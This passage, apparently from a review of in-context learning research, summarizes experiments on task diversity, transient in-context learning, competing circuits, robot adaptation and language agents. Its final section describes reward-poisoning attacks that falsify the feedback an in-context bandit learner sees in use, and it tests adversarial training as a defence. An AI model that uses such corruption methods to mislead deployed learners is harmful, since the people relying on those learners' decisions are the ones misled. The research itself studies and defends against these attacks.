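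The threshold depends on the network as well as the tasks. For a smaller transformer, the threshold was between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and it rose when that transformer was made deeper or wider. Stronger weight decay, a penalty that keeps the weights small, lowered the threshold but also worsened performance. When w had 16 or 32 numbers instead of eight, the threshold rose only about in proportion, although the number of tasks needed to cover the space grows exponentially.

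### In-context learning that fades

Chan and colleagues had stopped training after 500,000 steps. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained for up to 50 million steps on similar data. Every training sequence was bursty, so the network could always find the answer in its context, but its ability to learn from context peaked and then declined as it came to rely on labels stored in its weights. The training loss kept falling, so a developer watching only the loss would have missed the decline.

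Adding more characters slowed the decline of in-context learning, and moderately skewed character frequencies delayed it. Deeper networks lost the ability about as fast as shallower ones. A suitable penalty on large weights preserved the ability for as long as the experiment ran, but the networks then stored little information in their weights.

Singh and colleagues suggest that the two ways of solving the task compete for space in the network. As evidence, they report that wider networks lost the ability more slowly. They did not test large language models. Nobody had reported such a decline in those models, perhaps because language has many words and their frequencies are skewed.

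### Two circuits in a small transformer

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, traced what happens inside a network when it changes from one kind of solution to another. Each of their tasks was a Markov chain, which picks each symbol with probabilities that depend only on the previous one. With ten symbols, a chain is a ten-by-ten table of probabilities. They drew K tables at random and trained a two-layer transformer only on sequences from those chains. Each layer had an attention block and a feedforward block, which processes each position separately.

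During training, the network's forecasts came close to one of four strategies, which Gibson and colleagues treat as phases:

| | Based on single symbols | Based on neighbouring pairs |
|---|---|---|
| General: works for new chains | Forecast each symbol by its frequency so far | Forecast what followed the current symbol earlier |
| Memorizing: works for the K training chains | Identify the chain from symbol frequencies and use its stored table | Identify the chain from pairs and use its stored table |

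Suppose the sequence so far is A B A C A B A. Four of the seven symbols are A, so a forecast based on symbol frequencies gives A a probability of 4/7. The earlier As were followed by B, C and B, so a forecast based on pairs of adjacent symbols gives B a probability of 2/3. A memorizing network identifies the known chain that best explains these pairs and uses that chain's row for A. Choosing among K known tables takes less data than estimating the probabilities from scratch, but the network uses the wrong table when the chain comes from outside the pool.

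Every network started by using plain frequencies. When K was small, it then identified chains from frequencies and gradually shifted to identifying them from pairs. When K was large, it switched abruptly to the general strategy based on pairs. When K was in between, it made the same switch but later changed to memorizing.

To find the circuits responsible, Gibson and colleagues replaced the signal on one internal connection at a time with its average and measured how much the forecasts changed. The general strategy based on pairs uses an induction head, the matching circuit described in the previous section, and needs no stored table. In the first layer, each position receives a copy of the symbol before it. In the second layer, the current position attends to the positions whose copied symbol matches its own symbol and averages the symbols at those positions. In the example, the final A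 matches the positions holding B, C and B, so the forecast for B is 2/3.

The memorizing strategy based on pairs uses a different circuit, which Gibson and colleagues call a task recognition head. The first layer again combines each symbol with the one before it, and its feedforward block turns each pair into a list of numbers. The second attention block averages these lists over the whole sequence into a "task vector" that identifies the chain. The last feedforward block combines this vector with the current symbol to produce the stored probabilities.

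Gibson and colleagues tested this explanation by taking the task vector from a sequence of one chain and inserting it while the network processed a sequence from another. The network's predictions then followed the chain that had supplied the vector. This experiment shows that the network uses the information in the vector, which decoding does not show.

### A race between circuits and a limit on memory

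The lower threshold was at about 94 chains. The matching circuit takes about the same time to form however many chains there are, while memorizing takes longer with more chains. Gibson and colleagues argue that whichever circuit first makes better forecasts gains more influence on the output. Training then mostly improves that circuit, and the other hardly develops. Below the threshold, the memorizing circuit is the first to make better forecasts, even though matching would work.

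Near the threshold, which solution a network learns depends on chance. Gibson and colleagues trained 64 networks on the same 94 chains from different random starts. Some formed the matching circuit early, and others had not formed it after 50,000 steps. Identical training tasks also led to different kinds of behaviour in Lange and Sprekeler's bandit experiments.

Two interventions support the idea of a race. In one, Gibson and colleagues slowed the training of the first layer's attention to the preceding symbol, without changing what the network could compute, and the threshold roughly doubled. In the other, they sped up memorizing by feeding the chain's identity directly into the last feedforward block, and the threshold rose about tenfold. Limited storage alone would not explain the first result, since the network's size was unchanged.

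They also explained why the matching circuit appears so suddenly. Its two parts, copying the preceding symbol and searching for matches, are useful mainly together, so at first developing either one does little to reduce the loss. They analysed a simplified transformer and found that small regularities in the sequences still strengthen both parts. For example, the next symbol is slightly more likely than usual to be the one just before the current symbol. Once both parts are strong enough, the loss drops sharply. Gibson and colleagues removed this regularity by redrawing the second-to-last symbol in each sequence. Attention to the preceding symbol then grew with the square of training time instead of in proportion to it, as their equations predicted.

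The upper threshold was at about 7,000 chains and probably comes from a limit on what the network can store and retrieve. Between the two thresholds, the network first learns to handle new chains and then loses that ability if training continues. The time between the two events grows roughly as

1 / (7,000 − K)²

Halving the distance to the threshold therefore makes the general phase last about four times as long. Above the threshold, the network should never switch to memorizing. The figure of 7,000 is an extrapolation, because experiments can only run for a limited time. A second estimate, based on the share of chains that networks memorized, gave about 5,000.

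Gibson and colleagues built a minimal version of the task recognition head to find the bottleneck. The number of chains at which memorizing lost its advantage grew roughly exponentially with the size of the task vector. That number fell tenfold when they removed a hidden layer from the last feedforward block, while the depth of the first block made little difference. The main difficulty therefore seems to be turning the task vector into the right probabilities, more than telling the chains apart.

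This minimal circuit could also handle new chains if the task vector was large enough to encode about 100 transition probabilities and training included enough chains. Finding a task vector inside a network therefore doesn't show that the network only recognizes tasks from training.

### Why the general solution comes first

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, proposed an explanation that doesn't depend on particular circuits. The memorizing predictor fits the training data better, but it is more complex because it has to include every task. They treat training as a gradual shift of belief between this predictor and the general one. After N training steps, the log odds in favour of memorizing are

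γN¹⁻ᵅΔL − C

Here ΔL is the difference in training loss between the two predictors and C is the penalty for the extra complexity of memorizing. Wurgaft and colleagues estimated complexity from the size of the compressed code and data for each predictor. They fitted γ, α and an exponent inside C to the networks' behaviour. Early in training the penalty dominates and the general solution is ahead. Later the better fit outweighs it, and the odds are even at

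N* = (C / γΔL)^(1/(1−α))

If α were ½, doubling C would quadruple the time before memorizing takes over. A larger pool of tasks raises C and also shrinks ΔL, because the memorizing predictor becomes more like the general one. The length of the general phase therefore grows faster than linearly with the number of tasks.

With these three fitted constants, the formula closely predicted how transformers behaved on regression, classification and ball-and-urn tasks, including for pool sizes and training times not used in the fitting. The average R² for regression was 0.97. Wider networks had a smaller complexity penalty and memorized more. The weakest assumption is that compressed file size measures how hard a predictor is for a transformer to implement, which Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge.

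They also disagree about what happens with very large pools. Raventós and colleagues reported that more training moved networks trained on such pools closer to ridge regression. In the urn task, Wurgaft and colleagues found a slow drift towards memorizing even at high diversity. Their formula allows the wait before memorization to become practically endless when the memorizing and general predictors nearly agree, so a network could look permanently general in any experiment of ordinary length. The upper threshold that Gibson and colleagues estimated would mean some networks do stay general.

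*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026) questions whether the number of tasks is what matters. It studies linear regression with kernel methods, which use fixed features and so cannot develop new circuits. As the amount of training data grew, these methods first learned the average task, then a rule close to ridge regression, which depends on the average and spread of the tasks. With still more data, they learned the finer statistics of the task pool that pull forecasts towards the training tasks. On this view, the general solution is a partly learned version of the memorizing one.

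If so, a very small pool should be enough when its tasks are well placed. Turnbull and Simon chose four tasks in three dimensions, with an average of zero and equal spread in every direction, like the corners of a regular tetrahedron. A network with fixed features trained on them generalized almost perfectly and had not memorized them after a billion training samples.

They then trained ordinary transformers on pools of 256 regression tasks each. The pools had the same average and spread but differed in kurtosis, which measures how heavy a distribution's tails are compared with a normal distribution's. With an ordinary random pool, the transformer first approached the general solution and then began to memorize. When the excess kurtosis was cut to 30% of its usual size, memorizing began later, and when it was removed entirely, memorizing did not begin during the experiment. Since all the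 pools had the same number of tasks, a threshold stated only as a number of tasks omits the effect of kurtosis.

Turnbull and Simon tested only linear regression with normally distributed inputs, while the evidence for a race between circuits comes from Markov chains. Each account may be right about its own task. In both accounts, training can pass through general learning on the way to memorizing a finite pool of tasks.

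### The range of the training tasks

A large pool of training tasks can still cover a narrow range. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, trained transformers on part of the possible range and tested them on the rest. Each task was a regression rule w, a point on the surface of a sphere in ten dimensions. They trained only on points within an angle φ of a chosen pole, and the hardest test used points near the opposite pole. On that test, an exact Bayesian learner for the training tasks could do no better than settle on the nearest point at the edge of the training region.

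With φ below about 120°, the transformers worked well only inside the training region, though some did better outside it than the Bayesian learner would. Above 120°, they worked about equally well everywhere. With noisy answers the threshold rose to about 135°, and it was similar for a classification task. Varying the number of layers from two to ten did not change the threshold.

A training region of 120° covers about 94% of the sphere in ten dimensions, so the network had to extend its rule to only the remaining 6%. In three dimensions it covers 75%, yet the threshold was still near 120°, so a fixed share of the sphere doesn't explain the threshold.

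Goddard and colleagues also varied both the range and the number of training tasks across 480 networks. Networks trained on too few tasks failed on new tasks even inside the training region. Those trained on many tasks from a narrow region handled new tasks there but not elsewhere. Good performance everywhere required both many tasks and a wide range. With only a few examples, however, the narrowly trained networks predicted better inside their region than ordinary least squares, because training had already narrowed down where the answer lay.

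Hill and colleagues found that their transformers failed outside a 10-dimensional subspace, but they had tested them on rules at right angles to every training rule. Goddard and colleagues suggest that these tasks were too unlike the training tasks. A region around a pole, even a narrow one, includes some variation in every direction, while a subspace has none in some directions. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) defines diversity in terms of such subspaces. It shows that, with enough diversity, networks can solve tasks that had zero probability in training. Diversity also sped up training, because the networks first learned what the tasks had in common and then learned the differences much faster.

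### Consequences for training

A network trained on more varied tasks may still not become a general learner. The tasks may be too few for its size, cover too narrow a range, or change before it can benefit from what it learns. More training on the same pool of tasks can also make a network lose an ability to learn in context, and a larger network may lose it sooner because it can memorize more. This decline does not show in the training loss, so developers need to test on held-out tasks repeatedly during training. A robot simulator can keep producing new tasks, but a service trained on its own records has only the changes in those records.

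Most of these experiments keep the task fixed within each prompt, but *When Context Sticks* (Rød, Streit and colleagues, 2026) switched it abruptly, giving transformers examples of a linear function followed by examples of a quadratic one. The more linear examples came first, the worse the quadratic predictions were. Further quadratic examples reduced the error, but each helped less than the last. The order of the training tasks also mattered. Networks recovered fastest after sequential training on the type of function they had to switch to, and mixing the tasks at random produced the least robust behaviour.

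## Large agents in simulation, on robots and in language

Robots and language-model agents face more complex tasks than bandit and regression problems, and they can succeed on a new task in two ways. An agent can follow a robust policy that works in almost any conditions, like a person who crosses an icy yard with short, flat steps. It can also adapt by gathering information before it chooses how to act, like a person who tests the ground with one foot and then chooses a stride. Since either approach can succeed, good performance on unfamiliar tasks doesn't show whether an agent is adapting.

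Other tests can show whether an agent adapts. If it does, its performance should improve during an episode while the task stays the same, and erasing its memory should undo the improvement.

### A robot hand in a widening range of worlds

Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, trained a network entirely in simulation to turn a cube with a five-fingered hand. Ordinary software worked out which faces to turn, and the network only moved the fingers. Its inputs described the fingertips, the cube and the goal, but not the physical properties of the current simulation, such as gravity, friction or the cube's size. The network was an LSTM, so it could in principle infer these properties from how the cube moved.

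Training in many simulated versions of the physics, so that reality resembles one more version, is called domain randomization. Engineers usually set the ranges by hand. Akkaya and colleagues automated this, starting from a single environment based on measurements of the real robot:

1. Pick one physical parameter at random and set it to the lower or upper limit of its current range. Draw the other parameters from their own ranges.
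2. Run the policy and record how many goals it achieves.
3. When enough results for that limit have accumulated, average them. Above a high threshold, move the limit outward, and below a low threshold, move it inward.
4. In the remaining runs, draw every parameter from its current range and use the results to train the network.

By the end of meta-training, gravity ranged from 6 to 14 m/s² and the cube's size from 4.9 to 6.6 cm. The task distribution kept shifting, but a range widened only after the network performed well enough at its current limit. When Akkaya and colleagues instead trained new networks on fixed ranges, the widest ranges took the longest to learn.

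The clearest comparison used a simpler task, turning a plain block to a series of target positions, with at most 50 successes per attempt. Two networks trained for about 14 days each, one on hand-set ranges and the other on automatic ones. The network with hand-set ranges averaged 42.5 successes in simulation but only 2.7 over ten attempts on the real hand. The network with automatic ranges averaged 40.5 in simulation and 13.3 over ten attempts on the real hand. A third network, trained for longer, at larger scale and on still wider ranges, averaged 32.0 on the real hand. With the Rubik's cube, the best network completed a full scramble, which is as hard as solving the cube, in two of ten attempts.

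Akkaya and colleagues suspected that the network had to learn to adapt because the ranges had become too wide for it to memorize a solution for each environment (the previous section described when this happens in small networks). But a policy that grips every cube cautiously might also transfer well, so they tested for adaptation directly.

### Wiped memory, new physics and broken joints

They ran 10,000 simulated trials in which the hand had to flip the cube 50 times, and disturbed the system after the 10th and 30th flips. Without a disturbance, the time per flip fell to about 4 seconds, roughly 1.6 seconds less than the first flip took. The averages include only trials that reached 50 flips. Otherwise, trials with difficult physics would drop out of the average early, and the average time per flip would fall even if the network had learned nothing.

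The first disturbance erased the network's memory without changing the physics. Flips immediately slowed down, then sped up again. A policy that was merely robust would have had no useful information in memory to lose, so this is the best evidence that the network was adapting. But the slowdown was much smaller than the delay on the first flip, because the cube was already in a good position in the hand. Some of the 1.6 seconds therefore reflects an awkward starting position rather than learning.

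The second disturbance redrew all the physical parameters and kept the memory. Flips again slowed down and recovered, but the hand was more likely to drop the cube or get stuck than after a memory wipe. Akkaya and colleagues think the network kept making movements suited to the old physics. If so, outdated memory did more harm than no memory, as with the fixed-coin forecaster after ten heads. But some of the extra failures could have occurred because trials with difficult physics tend to end before the tenth flip, and redrawing the parameters brings difficult physics back.

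The third disturbance disabled a random joint. When a joint was broken from the start, the hand kept improving over all 50 flips, though it never did as well as an intact hand. When the joint broke partway through, failures jumped and then became less frequent, but the hand never did quite as well as one broken from the start. Akkaya and colleagues suggest that the network may have locked in information about the intact hand and become less adjustable, or that it may have had at least ten fewer flips to learn about the damage. Erasing the memory when the joint breaks would help decide between these explanations, because it should speed up recovery only if old information is interfering.

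Akkaya and colleagues also used a small separate network to guess from the LSTM's memory whether a physical property was above or below its average. Its guesses were close to chance at first. Within seconds it was right more than 80% of the time about the cube's size, but only 50% to 60% of the time about its mass. The researchers suggest that mass matters less when the hand turns the cube slowly. When the small network had to pick one of eight size ranges, which takes 3 bits of information, it got about 0.9 bits from the memory in under five seconds and little more after that.

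Networks trained on wider ranges had more readable memories. Among the block-turning networks, the accuracy of predicting the block's size from memory after 4.8 seconds rose from 68% for the narrowest ranges to 83% for the widest. The networks with wider ranges also trained for longer, so the ranges may not be the whole cause. As with Mikulik and colleagues' untrained LSTMs, the network may also never use the information that can be read from its memory. The memory wipe is stronger evidence that the network uses its memory, because it changed what the hand did.

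### DeepMind's Adaptive Agent

In the hand's simulations, the goal was always to turn a cube and only the physics differed. Bauer, Baumli and colleagues varied the goals, the terrain and the rules of the world in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023). Their Adaptive Agent (AdA) sees a simulated 3D world through a camera. A rule might turn a yellow sphere and a black cube into a purple cube when they are close together. Some or all of the rules can be hidden. When they are, the agent has to find out which objects to combine, and a wrong combination can destroy an object it needs.

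The system can generate more than 10⁴⁰ tasks, and training drew on a pool of 25 billion. The agent had one to six attempts at each task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds, and kept its memory between attempts. Most random tasks are too easy or too hard to teach it much, so the training program chose which tasks to use. One method compared the agent's score with that of a player that did nothing, and kept the task only if the two scores met certain conditions. The other kept an archive of the tasks with the highest estimated regret on the last attempt, and replaced the lowest-ranked task whenever a new one ranked higher. Both worked much better than drawing tasks at random. As with the robot hand, the tasks became harder as the agent improved.

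Bauer and colleagues tested the frozen agent, AdA, on 1,000 new tasks from the same generator. It improved with more attempts on over 80% of them, and the largest gain came between the first attempt and the second. As a control, they trained another agent that got only one attempt per task. AdA's first attempts were about as good as the control's, so learning to use several attempts had not made its first attempts worse. Its later attempts were better than the control's.

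They also designed 30 tasks by hand and gave them to AdA and human players. Both improved at a similar pace, although the humans reported lag, which may have lowered their scores. Humans could solve a few tasks that AdA could not, including one that required using one object as a tool to move another. Such situations are extremely rare in the training world.

A plain recurrent network of the same total size did not adapt on these tasks, while a recurrent network with attention over its past activations did nearly as well as a transformer. The robot hand's LSTM may have adapted because it only had to track a few physical properties. Agents trained on a pool of 25 billion tasks did better than agents trained on a pool of 200 million, and the difference was greater for the larger of two networks.

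AdA stopped improving after 13 attempts, about twice the maximum it had in training. RL² had a stricter limit in its mazes. When Bauer and colleagues trained AdA with up to 24 attempts and extended its memory, it kept improving over episodes of more than half an hour. Extending the memory without adding attempts did not help. An agent can apparently learn for somewhat longer than its training episodes lasted, but not indefinitely.

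### Robots with unfamiliar bodies

Walking robots offer a similar test outside simulation. LocoFormer, a controller from the company Skild AI, works without a description of the robot it is controlling. Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) trained it on about 100,000 randomly generated two-legged and four-legged robots, some with wheels. The controller is a transformer whose memory covers up to about 18 seconds and can include earlier falls.

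LocoFormer was tested in simulation on ten real robot designs that were not in the training set. The scores below measure progress towards a goal, with 1 as the maximum. TRON1, the hardest case for LocoFormer, is a two-legged robot without ankle joints.

| Controller | Average of ten robots | TRON1 |
|---|---|---|
| LocoFormer, no warm-up | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| LocoFormer, after 5 seconds of practice | 0.98 | 0.96 |
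| Recurrent network with the same training | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Transformer with a description of the body but a short memory | 0.78 | 0.07 |
| Transformer trained on that robot | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The first two rows are the cleanest comparison because they use the same weights and differ only in practice. They understate how much LocoFormer adapts, since it can also adapt while it is being scored. The transformer with a short memory remembered only its last 64 steps, little more than a second. Its low score on TRON1 suggests that a description of the body can't replace experience of how the body moves.

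Liu and colleagues also doubled the ranges of physical variation used in training. Robots of all four types then stayed upright longer on average when they had more time to adapt beforehand, whereas a fixed policy, however robust, would not have benefited from the extra time.

The team also changed the bodies of real robots during use. A four-legged robot with a locked knee first tipped forward, then shifted its weight and walked on three legs after two or three seconds. After the team cut off another robot's lower legs, it stepped in place for seven or eight seconds before finding that large thigh swings moved it forward. A wheeled robot switched to walking when its wheels locked and went back to rolling when they were released, so it could also drop an adjustment it no longer needed. These are individual demonstrations without success rates, but they come closer to a non-stationary stream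 than most of the evidence from large agents.

A policy can transfer well to new bodies without a long memory. In *Multi-Embodiment Locomotion at Scale with extreme Embodiment Randomization*, Bohlinger and Peters (2025) trained one policy on 50 robots and up to 10 million variations of them, using an architecture that takes the robot's body into account. The policy transferred to real robots it had not trained on. Like Akkaya and colleagues, they made the variations harder as performance improved. *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) describes a simple rule of this kind. One number between 0 and 1 scales all the ranges of variation. It rises by 0.01 after each run in which the robot stays up and follows its target speed closely enough, and falls by 0.01 otherwise. Widening the training range can therefore help make a policy robust, whether or not the policy also learns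 in use.

### Many control problems in one model

In *Vintix II*, Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2026) scaled up Lee and colleagues' decision-pretrained transformer, which predicts the best action from a record of experience. They trained a model with 928 million parameters on 209 tasks from ten areas, including robot arms, heating systems and simulated driving, and held back another 46 tasks from the same areas.

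They tested the model both with an expert's record in its context and with an empty context that it had to fill by acting. On a scale where random play scores 0% and the expert 100%, the model with an expert's record scored 102% on the new driving tasks and between 78% and 100% on new tasks in three areas of energy use and control. With an empty context, it did about as well in eight of the ten areas but worse on one set of robot-arm tasks and on tasks for two robot hands.

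These scores don't show how much the model learned from its context. Lengthening the expert's record from 500 to 4,000 steps helped in only three areas. In the others, 500 steps may have been enough, or the record may have helped little. On the training tasks, the model performed close to expert level from the first episode in four areas, so much of its skill was already in the weights.

Polubarov and colleagues also kept the situation fixed while lengthening the context. The model's choice of actions narrowed as the context grew, which they consider consistent with posterior sampling. The result shows that the context affects the actions, but many procedures other than posterior sampling also narrow their choices as data accumulate. The smaller model that Chen and colleagues tested failed stricter checks. Polubarov and colleagues say that the model they studied explores poorly and cannot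 transfer to domains with new kinds of inputs and actions.

Its training also shuffled the steps in each context. This is harmless for a fixed task, but if the task changes, the model has not learned to weight recent steps more than old ones, and the old ones remain until the context is full and new steps replace them.

### Language models that learn from failed attempts

Language models can learn from examples in a prompt, but they are less reliable when they have to gather the evidence themselves. Several groups have therefore meta-trained them on repeated attempts at the same task. In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave a model with 4 billion parameters three attempts at each task. After a failure, the model wrote a note about what went wrong to use in the next attempt. Actions in earlier attempts also received part of the reward for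 a later success, multiplied by 0.6 for each attempt further back. A failed first attempt that revealed enough to succeed on the second could therefore receive 0.6 of the reward for that success.

The control was the same model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, using the same number of attempts per training update. The table shows the percentage of tasks that the best ordinary method and the meta-trained agent, LaMer, solved within one attempt and within three. Sokoban is a box-pushing puzzle, and Webshop simulates online shopping.

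| Task | Ordinary, one attempt | Ordinary, three attempts | LaMer, one attempt | LaMer, three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6 | 44.1 | 42.4 | 55.9 |
| MineSweeper | 52.0 | 55.1 | 44.1 | 74.4 |
| Webshop | 73.4 | 75.2 | 67.8 | 89.1 |

In two of the three tasks, LaMer did worse than the ordinary agent on the first attempt and much better by the third, as expected if it used the first attempt to explore. But success within three attempts also rises for an agent that just tries something different each time. If all MineSweeper boards were equally hard, three independent attempts with a 44.1% chance each would solve 82.5% of them, more than LaMer did. Jiang and colleagues found that LaMer's attempts were more varied than the ordinary agent's, so variety could explain part of its advantage.

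Another experiment suggests that the notes also matter. Versions trained to keep only their notes solved 56.4% of Sokoban puzzles, compared with 34.8% for versions that kept only a record of their moves. Erasing the notes between attempts, as Akkaya and colleagues erased the hand's memory, would be a more direct test. LaMer also did better on types of household tasks it had not trained on. For example, it succeeded on 81.0% of tasks that involved cooling an object, compared with 58.1% for ordinary training.

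Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, used test tasks that differed more from the training tasks. They trained on five games, including Wordle and Blackjack, and tested on two others, maze navigation and the code-breaking game Mastermind. They argue that a test on the training games can't distinguish learning from memory of those games. They also measured success on the third attempt alone, which doesn't rise merely because the agent has had more chances. After this training, a 14-billion-parameter model matched OpenAI's much stronger GPT-5.2 on the new games and did far better than it did after ordinary reinforcement learning. Larger models gained more from the training. The context window limited the experiments to three attempts.

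Opponents are a harder case because they may change their behaviour in response to the agent. *MAGE* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained language agents against a varied population of opponents and rewarded only the last of several games, so an agent loses no reward by using the earlier games to study its opponent.

### Swapping histories

If an agent does badly on later tasks, it may have gathered too little information or failed to use what it had. Mittal, Castellani and colleagues (2026), in *LatentGym*, built a test that separates these failures. In one of their seven environments, the agent plays ten rounds of guessing a number between 1 and 1,000. It isn't told that the answer is always 137 or 793. Halving the range is a good strategy at first and takes about nine guesses, but an agent that notices the pattern can soon succeed in one or two.

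One agent, A, plays the first K of N tasks. A second agent, B, then takes over with A's full history in its context and plays the rest. B's total reward is

R(A → B) = rₖ₊₁ + … + r_N

where rᵢ is the reward on task i. Keeping B and replacing A measures how useful the information is that different agents gather. Keeping A and replacing B measures how well different agents use the same information. The method also gives a test for adaptation, since a policy that ignores its memory would earn the same on average whichever history it took over, as long as the later tasks were the same.

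Mittal and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash could fail even when the pattern was simple. Sometimes the models didn't look for a pattern, and sometimes they recognised it but didn't act on it reliably. They could also rely too heavily on a pattern described in the prompt. Newer models have since replaced all three and may not fail in the same ways. Training on whole sequences of related tasks improved both exploration and the use of information, and the gains carried over to hidden patterns and environments that were not in training. Agents trained with less feedback between tasks coped better when the feedback later changed. Agents that learn from context can also pick up misconduct they see there, as a later section describes.

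### Scores without an optimal learner

For coins and small bandits, researchers could compare a network with the best possible learner. No one can compute that learner for AdA's worlds or for a robot with a damaged leg, so these studies use other standards. Bauer and colleagues divide AdA's score by the score of a copy trained further on the test tasks. The standard for the walking robots is a controller trained on that specific robot, and for Vintix II it is an expert at each task.

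All of these standards rely on information that a newcomer lacks. Suppose a prize is in one of ten closed boxes and a player may open three. An expert who knows the box always succeeds, so an agent that finds the prize 30% of the time looks poor by comparison, although no learner could do better. The regret measure that Lin and colleagues define has the same limitation, because it compares the agent with the best policy for the task at hand, which already suits the task on the first attempt. However, they also compare their agents with special-purpose algorithms for the two test games, which is feasible only when the games are simple enough.

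The large-agent results therefore can't show that the agents are close to Bayes-optimal, or that they update probabilities at all. Comparing the same agent with and without its memory avoids this problem because it requires no outside standard, and these comparisons are the strongest evidence that agents this large still learn in their activations. But AdA, LaMer and the agents of Lin and colleagues all faced tasks that stayed the same from one attempt to the next. The tests in which the rules changed partway through used the robot hand and the walking robots, where a wrong belief about the body soon leads to a dropped cube or a fall. A language agent may get no such early sign that its notes are out of date.

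## Experiments with corrupted and adversarial data

Old evidence can mislead a learner by accident, as when a joint in a robot hand breaks and the robot's memory still describes the intact hand. Once a learner is in use, other people may supply some of its data, and some of them may mislead it deliberately because they gain if it learns the wrong thing. In reinforcement learning, the standard version of this threat is reward poisoning, in which someone corrupts the rewards the learner observes.

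False rewards can corrupt an ordinary agent only during training, because its choices no longer depend on rewards afterwards. An in-context learner keeps using rewards after training, so an attacker can change its behavior by falsifying the feedback it receives in use, without access to its weights or training data. This damage is easier to undo, because resetting the agent's memory removes what it learned from the false rewards, while poisoned weights need retraining.

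If one arm of a bandit has an average reward of 0.8 and another has 0.6, an attacker who can subtract 1 from 40% of the first arm's rewards can lower its observed average to 0.4. A learner that relies on these averages then settles on the worse arm. Because the error is a bias, more data won't correct it and will only make the learner more certain of the wrong choice.

### A bandit player trained against attackers

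Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2026), in *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, tested such attacks on the decision-pretrained transformer (DPT), which predicts the best arm from a record of pulls. Their bandits had five arms, with average payoffs drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and each game lasted 500 pulls. On each pull, the attacker had a 40% chance of being able to alter the reward. It saw the true reward, while the player saw only the final number. The attacker tried to lower the player's true total reward and was penalized if its changes exceeded a budget. In the main experiments, it shifted each reward it altered on a given arm by the same amount.

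The defence was to continue the transformer's training with attackers present:

1. Draw 200 bandits and give each one its own attacker.
2. Let the transformer play all of them while the attackers corrupt its record.
3. Update each attacker so that the transformer earns less true reward.
4. Update the transformer so that it predicts the truly best arm from the corrupted record.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 20 rounds.

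In the test, the defended transformer faced attackers trained against a different copy of it, so it could not have memorised their behaviour. The table gives the regret over 500 pulls, measured in true rewards. Picking arms at random would give a regret of about 167.

| Player | No corruption | Attackers trained against this player | Random corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPT, undefended | 11.5 | 59.4 | 37.2 |
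| DPT, trained against attackers | 13.0 | 24.2 | 38.7 |
| Thompson sampling | 8.7 | 94.3 | 34.2 |
| Robust Thompson sampling | 10.2 | 92.5 | 33.9 |
| UCB | 16.0 | 88.1 | 38.1 |
| Robust UCB | 15.8 | 82.5 | 31.8 |

Statisticians designed the robust versions of Thompson sampling and UCB for corrupted rewards. Robust UCB, for example, discards each arm's highest and lowest rewards before averaging the rest. Both methods did better after Sasnauskas and colleagues tuned them than with their recommended settings, so the comparison is fair to them. The defended transformer's attackers were not weak either, since Thompson sampling's regret against them was 106.3, higher than against the attackers that had trained against Thompson sampling.

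The researchers think the defended transformer uses what it learned about the tasks in training, so corrupted rewards that are implausible for such bandits have little effect on it. In the example above, the first arm's rewards would fall into two groups, one around 0.8 and a smaller one around −0.2. No arm in training had a negative average, so a player that has learned the task distribution can ignore the smaller group, while Thompson sampling averages the two.

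The damage grew with the share of rewards that attackers could corrupt. Thompson sampling's regret under attackers trained against it was 27.4 when they could corrupt 10% of rewards, 51.8 at 20% and 94.3 at 40%. Transformers trained at these rates had regrets of 14.2, 19.4 and 29.8, respectively. The defence also carried over to larger budgets. A transformer trained against attackers with a budget of 1 had a regret of 28.5 against attackers with a budget of 3, and 34.9 against those with a budget of 5.

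The exception was random corruption, in which the program drew a random shift for each arm. The defended transformer did no better than the undefended one and clearly worse than robust UCB. It also lost more to random corruption than to deliberate attacks, possibly because deliberate attacks follow a pattern, such as making good arms look bad, that a player can learn to expect in training. Training against random corruption alone helped in many cases, but much less than training against attackers that learn.

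The researchers also used algorithm distillation, the method of Laskin and colleagues, to train a transformer to imitate robust UCB. Under attack, the imitator did better than robust UCB and slightly better than the undefended DPT, but worse than the defended DPT. Extending algorithm distillation to corrupted rewards is harder because the method needs records of a learner that improves while under attack.

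### Attackers with a memory

A player can easily learn to detect an attacker that always shifts an arm's rewards by the same amount. Sasnauskas and colleagues therefore built adaptive attackers, using transformers of the same design as the player. These attackers could choose each false reward based on the game so far, so both sides were learning in their activations.

Against these attackers, the transformer trained on fixed shifts had a regret of 88.1, about as bad as the undefended transformer (97.9) and robust UCB (85.1), given margins of error of around 20. A transformer trained against adaptive attackers had a regret of 37.1, but it did worse than the transformer trained on fixed shifts in the easier conditions. Its regret was 21.3 compared with 13.8 on clean data, and 38.0 compared with 22.8 against attackers that used fixed shifts. The researchers call the last difference quite small,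 although 38.0 is two thirds higher than 22.8. They suggest training against a mix of both kinds of attacker but have not tried it.

These results fit the theory of meta-training if the attacker counts as part of the task. The network learns to correct for the kinds of attack included in its training, and a new kind is a change in the task distribution. Lee and colleagues' argument implies that a perfectly trained player would do posterior sampling with a correction for the corruption. This remains an idealisation, because nobody has proved that the joint training of player and attackers converges, and Chen and colleagues found that the ordinary DPT isn't an exact posterior sampler even on clean data.

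The argument also requires that the corrupted record still reveals which arm is best. An attacker who could replace every reward could make one bandit look exactly like another, and then no training would help.

### Related arms, mazes and the need for labels

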